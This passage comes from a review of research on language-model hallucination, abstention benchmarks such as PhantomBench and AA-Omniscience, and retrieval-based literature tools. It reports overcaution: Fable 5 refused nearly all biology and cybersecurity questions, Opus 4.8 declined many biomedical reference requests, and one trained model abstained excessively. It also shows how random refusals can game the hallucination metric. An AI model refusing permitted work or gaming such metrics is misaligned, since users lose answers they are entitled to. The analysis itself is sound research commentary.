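In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) used the same idea on a much larger scale. They recombined parts of real names into 62,411 new ones, including "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only names that never appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated or happened. They counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination.

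Six small open models claimed that the thing existed in 16.2% of cases on average, but explained its meaning in 33.4%. A question about meaning presupposes that there is something to explain, and the models often went along with it. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a newer commercial model, showed a larger gap on a sample of about 1,000 invented terms:

| Share of replies that did not abstain | Does it exist? | When? | Where? | What does it mean? |
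|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 1% | 4% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33% | 69% | 85% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 22% | 31% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6% | 14% | 27% | 42% |

Llama's low rates are less impressive because it also tended to abstain on common, real concepts. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) shows how answerable control questions can help detect whether a model abstains too often. A small on-device model invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, compared with roughly 26% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. The small model refused only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, so its refusals were selective.

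The rule that every answer is a hallucination is sometimes too strict. One invented term, "levamisole dermatitis", contains the name of a real drug, and a doctor could sensibly take it to mean a skin inflammation caused by that drug. A model that stated this reading plainly would count as hallucinating, although it would count as abstaining if it gave the reading as a guess.

In other cases the rule is too lenient, because the benchmark gives full credit to replies that abstain but also make false statements about related things. Jung and Gonen found such statements in 11 of the 64 abstaining replies they read. When asked where the nonexistent "Delta Air train crash" took place, for instance, one model correctly expressed doubt about the event but then described another incident involving a shuttle train at Los Angeles airport.

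Scientists seldom ask about things that don't exist, so these tests matter mainly if they predict how models handle obscure but real subjects. Jung and Gonen argue that the tests do predict this. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention on nonexistent concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare concepts (0.78) and only weakly with abstention on common ones (0.31).

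In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that their models usually abstained on made-up artworks and papers but tended to answer wrongly about real ones that few people know. This result is compatible with the high correlation, which shows only that the same settings produce more or less abstention, not which kind of subject produces more errors. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure paper leaves some trace in training, which makes the model more likely to guess. This fits the effect of familiar names that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude. If this explanation is right, tests with nonexistent papers may underestimate how often models invent details about little-known real ones.

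### False details in realistic questions

An otherwise sensible question can also contain a false detail. In 2025 Mahmud Omar and colleagues wrote fictional patient cases that each included one made-up disease, symptom or test. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* gives the examples "serum neurostatin", a nonexistent blood test, and "cardiac spiral sign". Across 300 queries, six models accepted or elaborated on the false detail 50% to 82% of the time.

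A one-line caution that the information might be inaccurate cut these errors "nearly in half", according to a senior author quoted in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. About half the errors therefore remained despite the warning. The test is also artificial because it uses invented terms, and a doctor is more likely to misremember the name of a real test than to make one up. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a review of such studies, classes it as not resembling real use because the misinformation was deliberate.

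The orthodontic study suggests that the prominence of the false detail matters little. Twenty of its questions were about something nonexistent, and 25 were realistic clinical questions that included a nonexistent detail, such as a made-up bracket system named among real ones. Allaf and Ozcan classed 29% of the responses to the first group and 25% of those to the second as potentially harmful to treatment, mostly because they described a nonexistent protocol as real. The software flagged responses as doing this if they were long and contained none of 36 hedging phrases. It could therefore have counted a long reply that firmly denied the protocol's existence as accepting it, unless the list also covered denials.

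False premises in science questions need not involve invented names. Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning*, collected flawed questions from about 100 students. One states that quenching and tempering, two different treatments of metal, are the same, and then asks about the role of enthalpy. The researchers put 1,000 such questions to four older models in three ways:

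| Share of flawed questions recognised | Plain question | Question with a hint | "Does this question have an issue?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 10% | 28% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14% | 25% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 11% | 40% | 95% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 49% | 88% |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that the models know about the flaws but don't use that knowledge when they answer. The last column probably overstates how much they know, because all 1,000 questions were flawed and a model that found fault with everything would have scored 100%. The gap between the first two columns is better evidence, because a mild hint also helped.

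A model can also overlook a flaw without inventing a finding. In the metallurgy example, GPT-4 ignored the false statement and gave a reasonable account of enthalpy, leaving the student's misconception uncorrected.

Newer models can also misreport what a field has established, even when they can make the right judgement. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, took 40 questions from newly accepted conference papers and excluded those papers from the models' search. When asked for a yes or no, GPT-6-Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied. In ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time, and otherwise usually described related work as having mostly answered the question. The models had search tools, so the experiment doesn't measure closed-book answering.

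### The invented eye disease

Bixonimania is a different case because text about it was available online. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented the condition, which supposedly causes sore eyes and pink eyelids in people who look at screens. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two preprints about it. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* reports that the team thanked colleagues at the Starship Enterprise in the preprints and stated in at least one that the entire paper was made up.

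By April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot was describing bixonimania as "intriguing and relatively rare", and Gemini was attributing it to blue light. Some of these replies were to questions that named the disease, and others were to questions that only described discoloured eyelids. The reports give examples but not how often the assistants presented the invented disease as real.

Osmanovic Thunström wanted to show how training data ends up in a model's answers. But the first replies came only a few months after the planted texts, and a model learns new text only when its developer trains it again. The earliest replies therefore seem more likely to have come from search, at least for Copilot, which was part of Microsoft's Bing search engine. Later models may well have learned about the disease in training.

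Either way, the assistants repeated a false source that existed rather than inventing the disease themselves. A claim-level checker that searched the web in 2024 could have labelled their statements as supported. But with PhantomBench's names, Jung and Gonen noticed that search often helps commercial assistants abstain, probably because it finds nothing.

### Which details models invent

None of these studies compares sample sizes, effect sizes and mechanisms in closed-book answers, but some offer indirect evidence. In PhantomBench, models more often supplied a meaning than a date for an invented term. They also invented more answers to questions about a term's uses, its origin or similar terms than to questions about dates and places. Jung and Gonen suggest that the first group of questions allows a wider range of plausible answers. If so, a mechanism should be easier to invent than a year.

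This pattern weakens for invented events and works, where several models named a place at least as often as they explained a meaning. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, supplied a place in 40% of cases and a meaning in 32%. The models may be supplying whatever kind of detail the subject normally has, such as a location for an event but not for a chemical term. For a scientific study, that would include a sample size and a *p*-value.

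The orthodontic results can't settle the matter. Potentially harmful inventions appeared in 70% of responses about nonexistent concepts in skull measurement and biomechanics, and in none of those about nonexistent cases and studies. This difference arose largely because Allaf and Ozcan defined an invented protocol as a danger to treatment and an invented trial as only an obstacle to checking.

There is more direct evidence on numbers, though from models that were given data. *Paper Pilot* (2026) reports an experiment in which models wrote the results sections of three scientific papers from small tables of data. The task also called for some findings that could not be drawn from the tables. GPT-4o-mini made up a number for every such finding, and GPT-5.2 for 73% of them. They invented *p*-values below 0.001, processing times and hours of computing, and never pointed out that the data were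 missing. When rules required a placeholder for any missing result, the rates fell to 27% and zero respectively. A model answering from memory has even less information to work from, but its task is also less likely to require a particular missing result.

Invented findings are hard to count automatically. *Provenance Before Prose* (2026) describes a program that flagged numbers in clinical trial reports when it could not match them to the evidence. The researchers sorted the flags and found that many were harmless mismatches or mistakes by the program. Of the reports that a model wrote freely, 5.9% contained an invented statistical result. The method that allowed only numbers supported by the evidence had the most flags but produced no invented results.

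## Tests of whether models admit what they do not know

Admissions of ignorance are easier to count than invented findings, provided that every question has one short, established answer. AA-Omniscience is a benchmark of this kind from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models. The original version, described by Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business; law; health; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics.

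### The questions and the grades

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from official documentation and other authoritative sources, and revised or removed ambiguous ones. One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, and the final version asks for the Privy Council case that did so in 2020. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many companies to keep the set hard. A typical question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place.

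The tested models have no search tool and no documents. Their prompt asks for the answer alone and tells them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. It doesn't state how much a wrong answer costs, as the open rubrics of Kalai and colleagues would. A separate model then compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades:

| Grade | When it applies | Example for coal coke |
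|---|---|---|
| Correct | the reply matches the reference answer | 24.8 |
| Partly correct | the reply is accurate but has the wrong level of detail | 25 |
| Incorrect | the reply contradicts the reference answer | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | the model refuses, asks for more context or says it doesn't know | "I'm not certain of the exact value" |

A hedged reply can count as not attempted even if it contains the right answer. The grader's instructions include a question about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, with a sample reply that admits to not knowing but gives Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. Ginet is the right answer, but the reply neither gains nor loses points. It might still be useful to a philosopher who could look up both names.

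If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted answers, and *n* is their total, then

accuracy = *c*/*n*

AA hallucination rate = *i*/(*p* + *i* + *a*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)/*n*

(Artificial Analysis originally called the net score the Omniscience Index.)

Jackson and colleagues avoided questions about publishing details and page numbers, so the benchmark reveals little about fabricated references. Every question has a known answer, so the benchmark tests whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge rather than gaps in scientific knowledge.

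### Two models from the November 2026 table

Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of Artificial Analysis' test. But its net score of 46 is well below the 54 of Gemini 4 Carbon, which has an AA hallucination rate of 11%.

Carbon's accuracy follows from those two figures. Let *A* be the accuracy and *h* the AA hallucination rate, both as fractions. Wrong answers then make up *h*(1 − *A*) of the total, so

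net score/100 = *A* − *h*(1 − *A*)

*A* = (net score/100 + *h*)/(1 + *h*) = (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11 ≈ 0.59

This 59% is calculated from rounded published scores, so it could be off by about half a point. For Fable, subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives 22% wrong answers. Dividing that by the 32% of questions it did not answer correctly gives an AA hallucination rate of about 69%.

| Per 100 questions, rounded | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Net score | AA hallucination rate |
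|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11% |

Fable gives nine more right answers than Carbon, but also about seventeen more wrong ones. If a right answer earns one point, the two models tie when a wrong answer loses roughly half a point. Someone who checks every answer anyway might set the penalty lower and choose Fable, but a scientist who would build an experiment on the answer should choose Carbon.

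Chance in the selection of questions can't plausibly explain the eight-point gap between Fable and Carbon. With 3,000 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 points for Fable's net score and 1 point for Carbon's. Chance could plausibly explain the gap between Fable and Claude Opus 5.5, which is second with 48.

### How to read the AA hallucination rate

The name suggests the share of answers that are false, but the formula leaves correct answers out of the denominator. Four constructed models show what follows from that:

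| Constructed model | Right | Wrong | Declined | AA hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little and usually declines | 5 | 5 | 90 | 5% | 0 |
| Knows a lot and seldom declines | 95 | 4 | 1 | 80% | 91 |
| Answers everything | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 20 |
| The same model, declining half the questions at random | 30 | 20 | 50 | 29% | 10 |

The second model gives fewer false answers than the first, yet its AA hallucination rate is fifteen times as high. The last two rows are more worrying, because they show that a model can cut its rate from 100% to 29% by tossing a coin to decide whether to answer each question, even if it cannot tell which questions it would get right.

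Real models come close to the first row. On the older version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters, with the lowest AA hallucination rate, 1%. A model that small can hold few specialist facts, so it presumably declined to answer nearly every question. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, 26%, with an accuracy of 16%. Those figures imply about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions, more than it got right.

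The net score is harder to improve by declining questions at random, because random refusals move it towards zero and so raise it only for models that score below zero. A model that refused every question would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in the original study. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that even the model that declined most often attempted 42% of the questions. The best models now score around 50, so refusing every question is no longer competitive.

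Of Carbon's answers that were clearly right or clearly wrong, about 93% were right. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 93% of the whole set right by answering every question, but no model has exceeded 68%. Carbon must therefore have declined mostly where it would have been wrong. This is good evidence that a current model can recognise many of the gaps in its knowledge, at least when the questions are short and factual and the prompt invites it to abstain.

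Artificial Analysis also combines its benchmarks into an overall Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of the Index, and one minus the hallucination rate contributes another 5%. A model that refused every question would get a third of the points available for AA-Omniscience, because its hallucination rate would be zero.

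A model can lower its score by answering more questions correctly. Fable left ten questions per hundred unanswered or partly answered. If it answered five of those correctly, its accuracy would rise to 73%. But its AA hallucination rate would also rise, to 81%, because its 22 errors would be out of 27 responses that were not correct, instead of 32. Its contribution to the Index would fall from about 8.4 points to 8.2.

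### What has changed since November 2025

When Artificial Analysis published *AA-Omniscience* (2025), every model tested except Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 was more likely to give a false answer than a correct one. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5 had an AA hallucination rate of 81% and gave more wrong answers than right ones.

Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a net score of 13 for that model, with an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. A later table from Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 at 57% accuracy, and by summer 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 65%. In the last results for the original version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Fable 5.1.

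The share of wrong answers in the next table is the accuracy minus the net score. Carbon's accuracy is the derived figure from above.

| Model | Version of the benchmark | Right | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | original | 36% | 31% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | original | 53% | 40% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5 | original | 65% | 22% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | original | 67% | 24% | 43 |
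| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 54 |

Anthropic's and Google's models improved in different ways. Between Claude Opus 4.1 and Fable 5.1, on the same version of the test, right answers rose by 31 points and wrong answers fell by only 7. Nearly all of the gain came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1 also left fewer questions unanswered than Opus 4.1, and when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 73% of the time, up from 48%. Some of that increase is to be expected, because the questions a better model still gets wrong may have especially plausible false answers.

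Google's models mostly stopped guessing. Between Gemini 3 Pro and Carbon, the share of wrong answers fell from about 40% to 5%, while accuracy rose by about 6 points. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributed Argon's improvement on the overall Index partly to fewer hallucinations, and Argon has the lowest AA hallucination rate in the table, 4%. However, Argon is not among the top three by net score, so its accuracy can't be much above 49%. It may be declining to answer many questions that it could have answered correctly.

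Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. The company removed questions that models had come to answer too easily, along with the 600 questions it had made public, and it added new questions and corrected faulty ones. Most models score lower as a result, but Fable 5.1's net score went up by three points. Correcting faulty questions may have helped it, because a wrong reference answer penalises a model that gives the right one. If anything, Google's drop in wrong answers is more impressive because the easy questions were removed.

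The grader has also changed. The original study used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade answers, and in August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced a later Gemini model with GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' Index scores changed by less than a point, but the Index averages several benchmarks, so the effect on AA-Omniscience scores could be larger.

Some of the early rise probably came from how Jackson and colleagues chose the questions. They screened them against the models of 2025, which tends to keep questions that those models happened to get wrong and so lower their scores relative to those of later models. Nobody has measured how much this contributed, though it can hardly account for a 28-point rise in the best accuracy.

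### The newest models and developers' own figures

The version 1.1 table does not yet list Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, the three models at the top of the overall Index. Their Index ranks are a poor substitute for results in this table, because Jackson and colleagues found that a high Index score did not reliably go with a low AA hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts Neon one point above Carbon on the Index and mentions small improvements in knowledge work, visual reasoning and coding. None of these areas tests factual recall, so there is no particular reason to expect Neon to abstain better than Carbon.

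Developers also publish their own results. According to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch, Neon had the lowest hallucination rate yet in Google's internal tests with Antigravity, its coding tool, but the report gives no figure. Even with a figure, a low rate would mean little unless Google also published how often the model declined to answer and how often it was right. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a net score. Once that score is above zero, a model can't improve it simply by refusing difficult questions at random.

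### Scores for science and health

At the launch, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest net score overall, but Grok 4 had the highest both in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The smaller Grok 4 Fast was seventh in science and sixteenth overall. A scientist who chose a model by its overall rank could therefore have missed the one that scored highest in their field.

The current results by field are less helpful than they look, because Artificial Analysis shows them as a chart that colours the best model in each field green and the worst red. A model with a green square for health did better than its competitors but could still have got a large share of the questions wrong.

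The science scores are also harder to interpret because an older model can answer when Claude Fable 5 declines a request for safety reasons. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks in the Index for this reason, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis counted those answers as Fable 5's. Part of Fable 5's record on science may therefore reflect the behavior of Opus 4.8, which declined more than half of the requests for biomedical references from Topaz and colleagues.

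Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. AA-Omniscience grades a safety refusal as "not attempted", the same as an honest "I don't know", so a refusal lowers the AA hallucination rate if no other model answers instead.

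### Questions that nobody can answer

A model may be unable to recall a known fact, such as the heating value of coke. Other questions, perhaps including the botanist's about street lighting and nectar, have no answer in the literature. A model that has learned to notice when it can't recall a fact may still fail to notice when no answer has been published.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that call for something other than a definite answer. The datasets cover five kinds of problem, for which the botanist might supply these constructed examples:

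- **Unknown answer.** How does street lighting affect the nectar of a species that nobody has studied?
- **Missing information.** How much less sugar does the nectar contain? (The question names neither plant nor lamp.)
- **False premise.** Why do evening primrose flowers close at dusk?
- **Matter of taste.** Which hawkmoth is the most beautiful?
- **Outdated information.** How many studies of light pollution came out this month?

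A model should sometimes do more than decline to answer. For the question with a false premise, it should point out that the flowers open around dusk, and for the one with missing information, it should ask which plant the botanist means.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that larger models were hardly better than smaller ones at admitting what they did not know. AA-Omniscience produced a similar result at its launch, when larger open models knew more but did not consistently have lower AA hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B, for instance, had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2.

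More surprisingly, training models to reason before they answer made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where this training is meant to help. One plausible reason is that such training usually relies on problems with a checkable answer, so a model may never be rewarded for saying "this can't be solved" and doesn't learn to say it.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) adds that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem has no solution and still fail to say so. Ahn and colleagues found a similar gap between judging a flawed question and answering it. If models already recognise unsolvable problems, developers may need to change only how the models respond, which should be easier than teaching them to recognise such problems.

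All of the models in AbstentionBench date from mid-2025 or earlier, so its result on reasoning may not hold for newer models. Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon both run with high reasoning, yet they have the two lowest AA hallucination rates in the current table. More reasoning also seems to make little difference to factual recall. GPT-6 Astra's net score was 44 at high effort and 43 at the next level up. But these tests used questions with known answers, and the results may not carry over to open scientific questions. In Zyskind's experiment on newly accepted papers, GPT-6 Astra almost always recognized that a question was unstudied when asked directly, but it seldom said so in an ordinary answer.

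### Training a model to abstain

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain if the reward treats abstaining differently from answering wrongly. In a common form of this training, the model attempts the same question several times. The training program scores each attempt, then makes those that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at a hard question, of which two are right, four are wrong and two are "I don't know". With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong answer, the average is

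average reward = (right − *L* × wrong)/attempts

| Penalty | Average reward | Right answer, relative to average | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 0 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| *L* = 1 | −0.25 | +1.25 | +0.25 | −0.75 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, training discourages abstentions and wrong answers equally, which fits the collapse of abstention in *TruthRL*. With a penalty of 1, abstaining becomes more likely on this question. On an easier question with five right answers, one wrong answer and two abstentions, the average reward would be +0.5, and training would push the model towards answering. Training therefore favours abstaining when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which is the 50% threshold that Kalai and colleagues derive for *L* = 1.

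The same arithmetic explains why the small model in *KARL* came to abstain too often. If six of the eight attempts are wrong and the other two are abstentions, each abstention scores 0.75 above the average, and no attempt scores higher.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* rewarded an openly uncertain answer as highly as a correct one, so a model could earn full marks by expressing doubt about everything. The model's frequent abstentions after training therefore can't show by themselves that it had learned to tell what it knows from what it doesn't. It abstained only half as often on GPQA's science questions as on PopQA's factual ones, which is a little odd, although GPQA is multiple-choice and a model can often reason its way to one of the options.

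### The answers that abstention withholds

The value of abstaining depends on how many of the withheld answers would have been right. Nobody has published what Carbon would have answered if it had been forced to, but the results of its rival, Fable, allow a rough estimate. If Carbon had answered every question and matched Fable's 68 right answers per hundred, it would have given 32 wrong ones. By declining, it would then have withheld about nine right answers per hundred questions and avoided about 27 wrong ones. Most researchers would accept losing one right answer to avoid three wrong ones.

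The trade-off was much worse for Claude Opus 4.8 in the experiment by Topaz and colleagues, where it lost about five verifiable references for each fabrication it avoided. The two tasks and the models differ greatly, but the contrast shows why a low error rate is not enough to recommend a model that often declines to answer.

A model could avoid some of this loss by stating how confident it is instead of withholding the answer. Training can reward honest confidence with a rule that meteorologists have long used to score forecasts, the Brier score. Let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *q* be the confidence that the model states. The reward is

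*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*. Suppose the figure of 18% less nectar sugar has a one-in-five chance of being right. The expected reward is 0.04 if the model states 20% confidence and −0.45 if it states 90%. Because the reward favours both accurate answers and honest confidence, it gives the model no incentive to hide a doubtful answer.

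The reader then decides how much confidence is enough. A botanist writing a review article would leave out a figure with a confidence of 20%, while a colleague planning a pilot study might still use it to decide how many plants to measure. Both would need the stated confidence to be accurate in their own field, and a model that is well calibrated on average can still be far too confident about a narrow subject such as nectar.

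## Comparisons with models that can search

An ideal comparison would change only whether the model can search. Few studies do this. More often, one team tests a model without search and another tests a different model with search, using different questions and a different prompt. Any of these changes could explain the gap in error rates.

*Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support* (2025) comes close to an ideal comparison. The researchers asked GPT-4o 130 practical questions about neurology, four times each, and used guidelines from the American Academy of Neurology to grade the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong. Without retrieved documents, 60% of the model's answers were correct and 12% were wrong. With them, 87% were correct and 4% were wrong. If the document collection included the guidelines, this is close to a best case, because the right answer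 was always available to retrieve. A Llama system with web search got 67% correct, but the study did not test that system without search, so the result doesn't show how much search helped.

### OpenScholar

A much larger comparison comes from Asai, He and colleagues (2024), in *OpenScholar*. OpenScholar is a system that answers questions about the scientific literature using a database of 45 million open-access papers. It works in four steps:

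1. The software divides the papers into passages of about 250 words and finds the 100 passages closest in meaning to the question. It adds abstracts from the index Semantic Scholar and results from a web search of academic sites.
2. A second program reads each passage alongside the question, ranks the passages and keeps the best ones (ten, for questions that need several papers).
3. A language model writes an answer with numbered references to those passages. It then suggests up to three improvements to its own draft and makes them, searching again if something is missing.
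4. The model checks that every statement in need of a source has one, and adds any that are missing.

The researchers ran the system with GPT-4o and with a small Llama model they had trained for the task. For comparison, they had ordinary models answer from memory and list the papers they cited, then checked whether the titles existed.

| Share of cited papers that do not exist | Computer science | Biomedicine |
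|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from memory | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, from memory | 78.1% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 78.7% | 94.8% |
| OpenScholar with the small Llama model | 0% | 0% |

The zeros follow from OpenScholar's design. It cites by giving the number of a passage it has just received, so it cannot make up a title. This is a good reason to use such a system, but the zeros don't show whether the model itself has become more accurate about which papers exist.

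GPT-4o's rates are also far above the 20% and 36% it reached in the psychiatric reviews and the biomedical passages. The questions are probably part of the reason, since experts wrote them to require several papers and some asked about very recent work. A stricter title check could also have contributed. The preprint's abstract gives GPT-4o's range as 78–90%, which doesn't match the 94.8% in its results. Press reports have since repeated the lower range.

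The experiment's most useful tests for judging memory are those run on GPT-4o in three setups: alone, with retrieved passages added to the question, and inside the full OpenScholar system.

| Test (scores out of 100) | GPT-4o alone | With passages | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions on biomedical papers | 65.8 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| True-or-false biomedical claims | 77.8 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
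| Questions about a single AI paper (word overlap with a reference answer) | 21.2 | 18.3 | 18.7 |
| Literature questions in computer science, rubric score | 45.0 | 52.4 | 57.7 |
| The same questions, citation score | 0.1 | 31.1 | 39.5 |

Retrieval made the answers modestly more accurate and their sources far more reliable. On the true-or-false claims, GPT-4o gained only 1.5 points from the passages, so the model already contained most of the knowledge it needed. Without the passages, it was much worse at identifying where that knowledge came from.

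The last two rows probably exaggerate the effect somewhat. In the rubric for the computer science questions, 40% of the score depends on general qualities that include citations and excerpts, which a model without documents can hardly supply. For answers from memory, Asai and colleagues judged each real reference by its abstract alone, but a paper may support a claim that its abstract doesn't mention.

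Comparisons between models with and without search also depend heavily on the quality of the search system. When the researchers removed the ranking program from the GPT-4o version, its citation score fell from 39.5 to 22.9 and its rubric score from 57.7 to 52.4, although the model and the database stayed the same.

### What the experts preferred

Asai and colleagues then had doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers answer 108 literature questions in their own fields, spending an average of 56 minutes on each answer. Sixteen experts compared these answers with the models' answers, and none graded answers to their own questions.

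| Compared with the human answer | Preferred | Tied | Not preferred | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from memory | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% | 69.7% |
| OpenScholar, small Llama model | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% | 72.1% |
| OpenScholar, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% | 80.0% |

The experts found nearly 70% of GPT-4o's answers from memory useful, although those answers had a citation score of 0.7 out of 100 on the same set of questions. The experts spent about five minutes on each comparison, too little time to look up many references, and they seem to have been judging other qualities. Of 59 written explanations analysed, 29% mentioned coverage and only 9% mentioned citations. GPT-4o from memory had the highest average rating for organisation of the three systems but lost, mainly because its answers left things out.

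OpenScholar's answers were at least twice as long as the human ones, which could have made experts favor them. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o shorten 50 of the answers to about 333 words, close to the human average. Experts preferred the shortened answers to the human ones or called a tie 75% of the time, compared with 77% for the full-length answers, so length doesn't explain much of the result.

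*Nature* published the OpenScholar paper in February 2026. Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026), puts OpenScholar's correctness 6.1% above GPT-4o's and 5.5% above that of PaperQA2, another literature system. The preprint's abstract gave 5% and 7%, but the new figures exactly match the gaps between the scores in the preprint's results (51.1 against 45.0 and 45.6), so the main experiment seems unchanged. The answer lengths did change, and Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* reports that the two OpenScholar versions averaged 1,447 and 706 words, 3.4 and 1.7 times the human average of 424.

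The *Nature* article is recent, but it tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024, so its fabrication rates do not necessarily apply to current models. Ai2, the research institute that built OpenScholar with the University of Washington, describes two successors in its note *Now in Nature* (2026): a report generator in its Asta tool, and DR Tulu, which searches in several steps.

### Whether the models searched

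Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of computer science papers, with online search and step-by-step reasoning switched on for half of the requests. The average fabrication rate was 52.7% without them and 54.8% with them. For nine of the models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. It fell by almost 8 points for ERNIE, but rose from 43% to 59% for GPT-5 and from 76% to 95% for ByteDance's Seed.

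Most of the models probably searched seldom or never, since models that had looked for papers would be unlikely to invent just as many as before. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, fabricated 87.47% of its references offline and 87.48% online. Xu and colleagues sent their requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, and they acknowledge that its settings may not have activated the companies' own search tools. Their prompt also asked for references "based on your knowledge" of the field, which gives a model little encouragement to search. Because search and reasoning changed together, it is impossible to tell which of them made GPT-5 worse.

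The experiment therefore can't show that search is useless against fabricated references. The same doubt applies to the test in which these models scored 38% at judging whether references were real, since it relied on the same kind of setting.

Rao and Callison-Burch avoided this problem by using each company's own interface and forcing search on. They point out that general-purpose layers do not support the necessary settings. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the titles and first authors of 931 papers and asked for complete references. This is easier than naming a suitable paper, since the models only had to look up the details, but only 50.9% of the references were correct in every field.

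Accuracy across individual fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for highly cited ones. Rao and Callison-Burch take this as a sign that the models rely on memory even when they can search. That is plausible, but delays in search engine indexing could also explain part of the gap. For AI papers, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those published in 2026. GPT-5's knowledge ends in October 2024, so it can't have remembered either group, and the researchers attribute the drop to search engines not having indexed the newest papers. When they gave the models the official record for each paper and asked for corrections, the share of fully correct references rose to 78.3%.

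### ChatGPT in its default form

Most people use an assistant with its default settings and let it decide when to search. Bernstein, Bol and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, tested this in orthopaedics. They turned 70 recommendations from four clinical guidelines into questions and asked for supporting references. Five medical students each put all 70 questions to ChatGPT and checked the references against PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. Of the 2,736 references, 195 (7.1%) were fabricated and 1,350 (49.3%) were correct in all seven fields. Only 28 of the 350 responses had no errors in their references.

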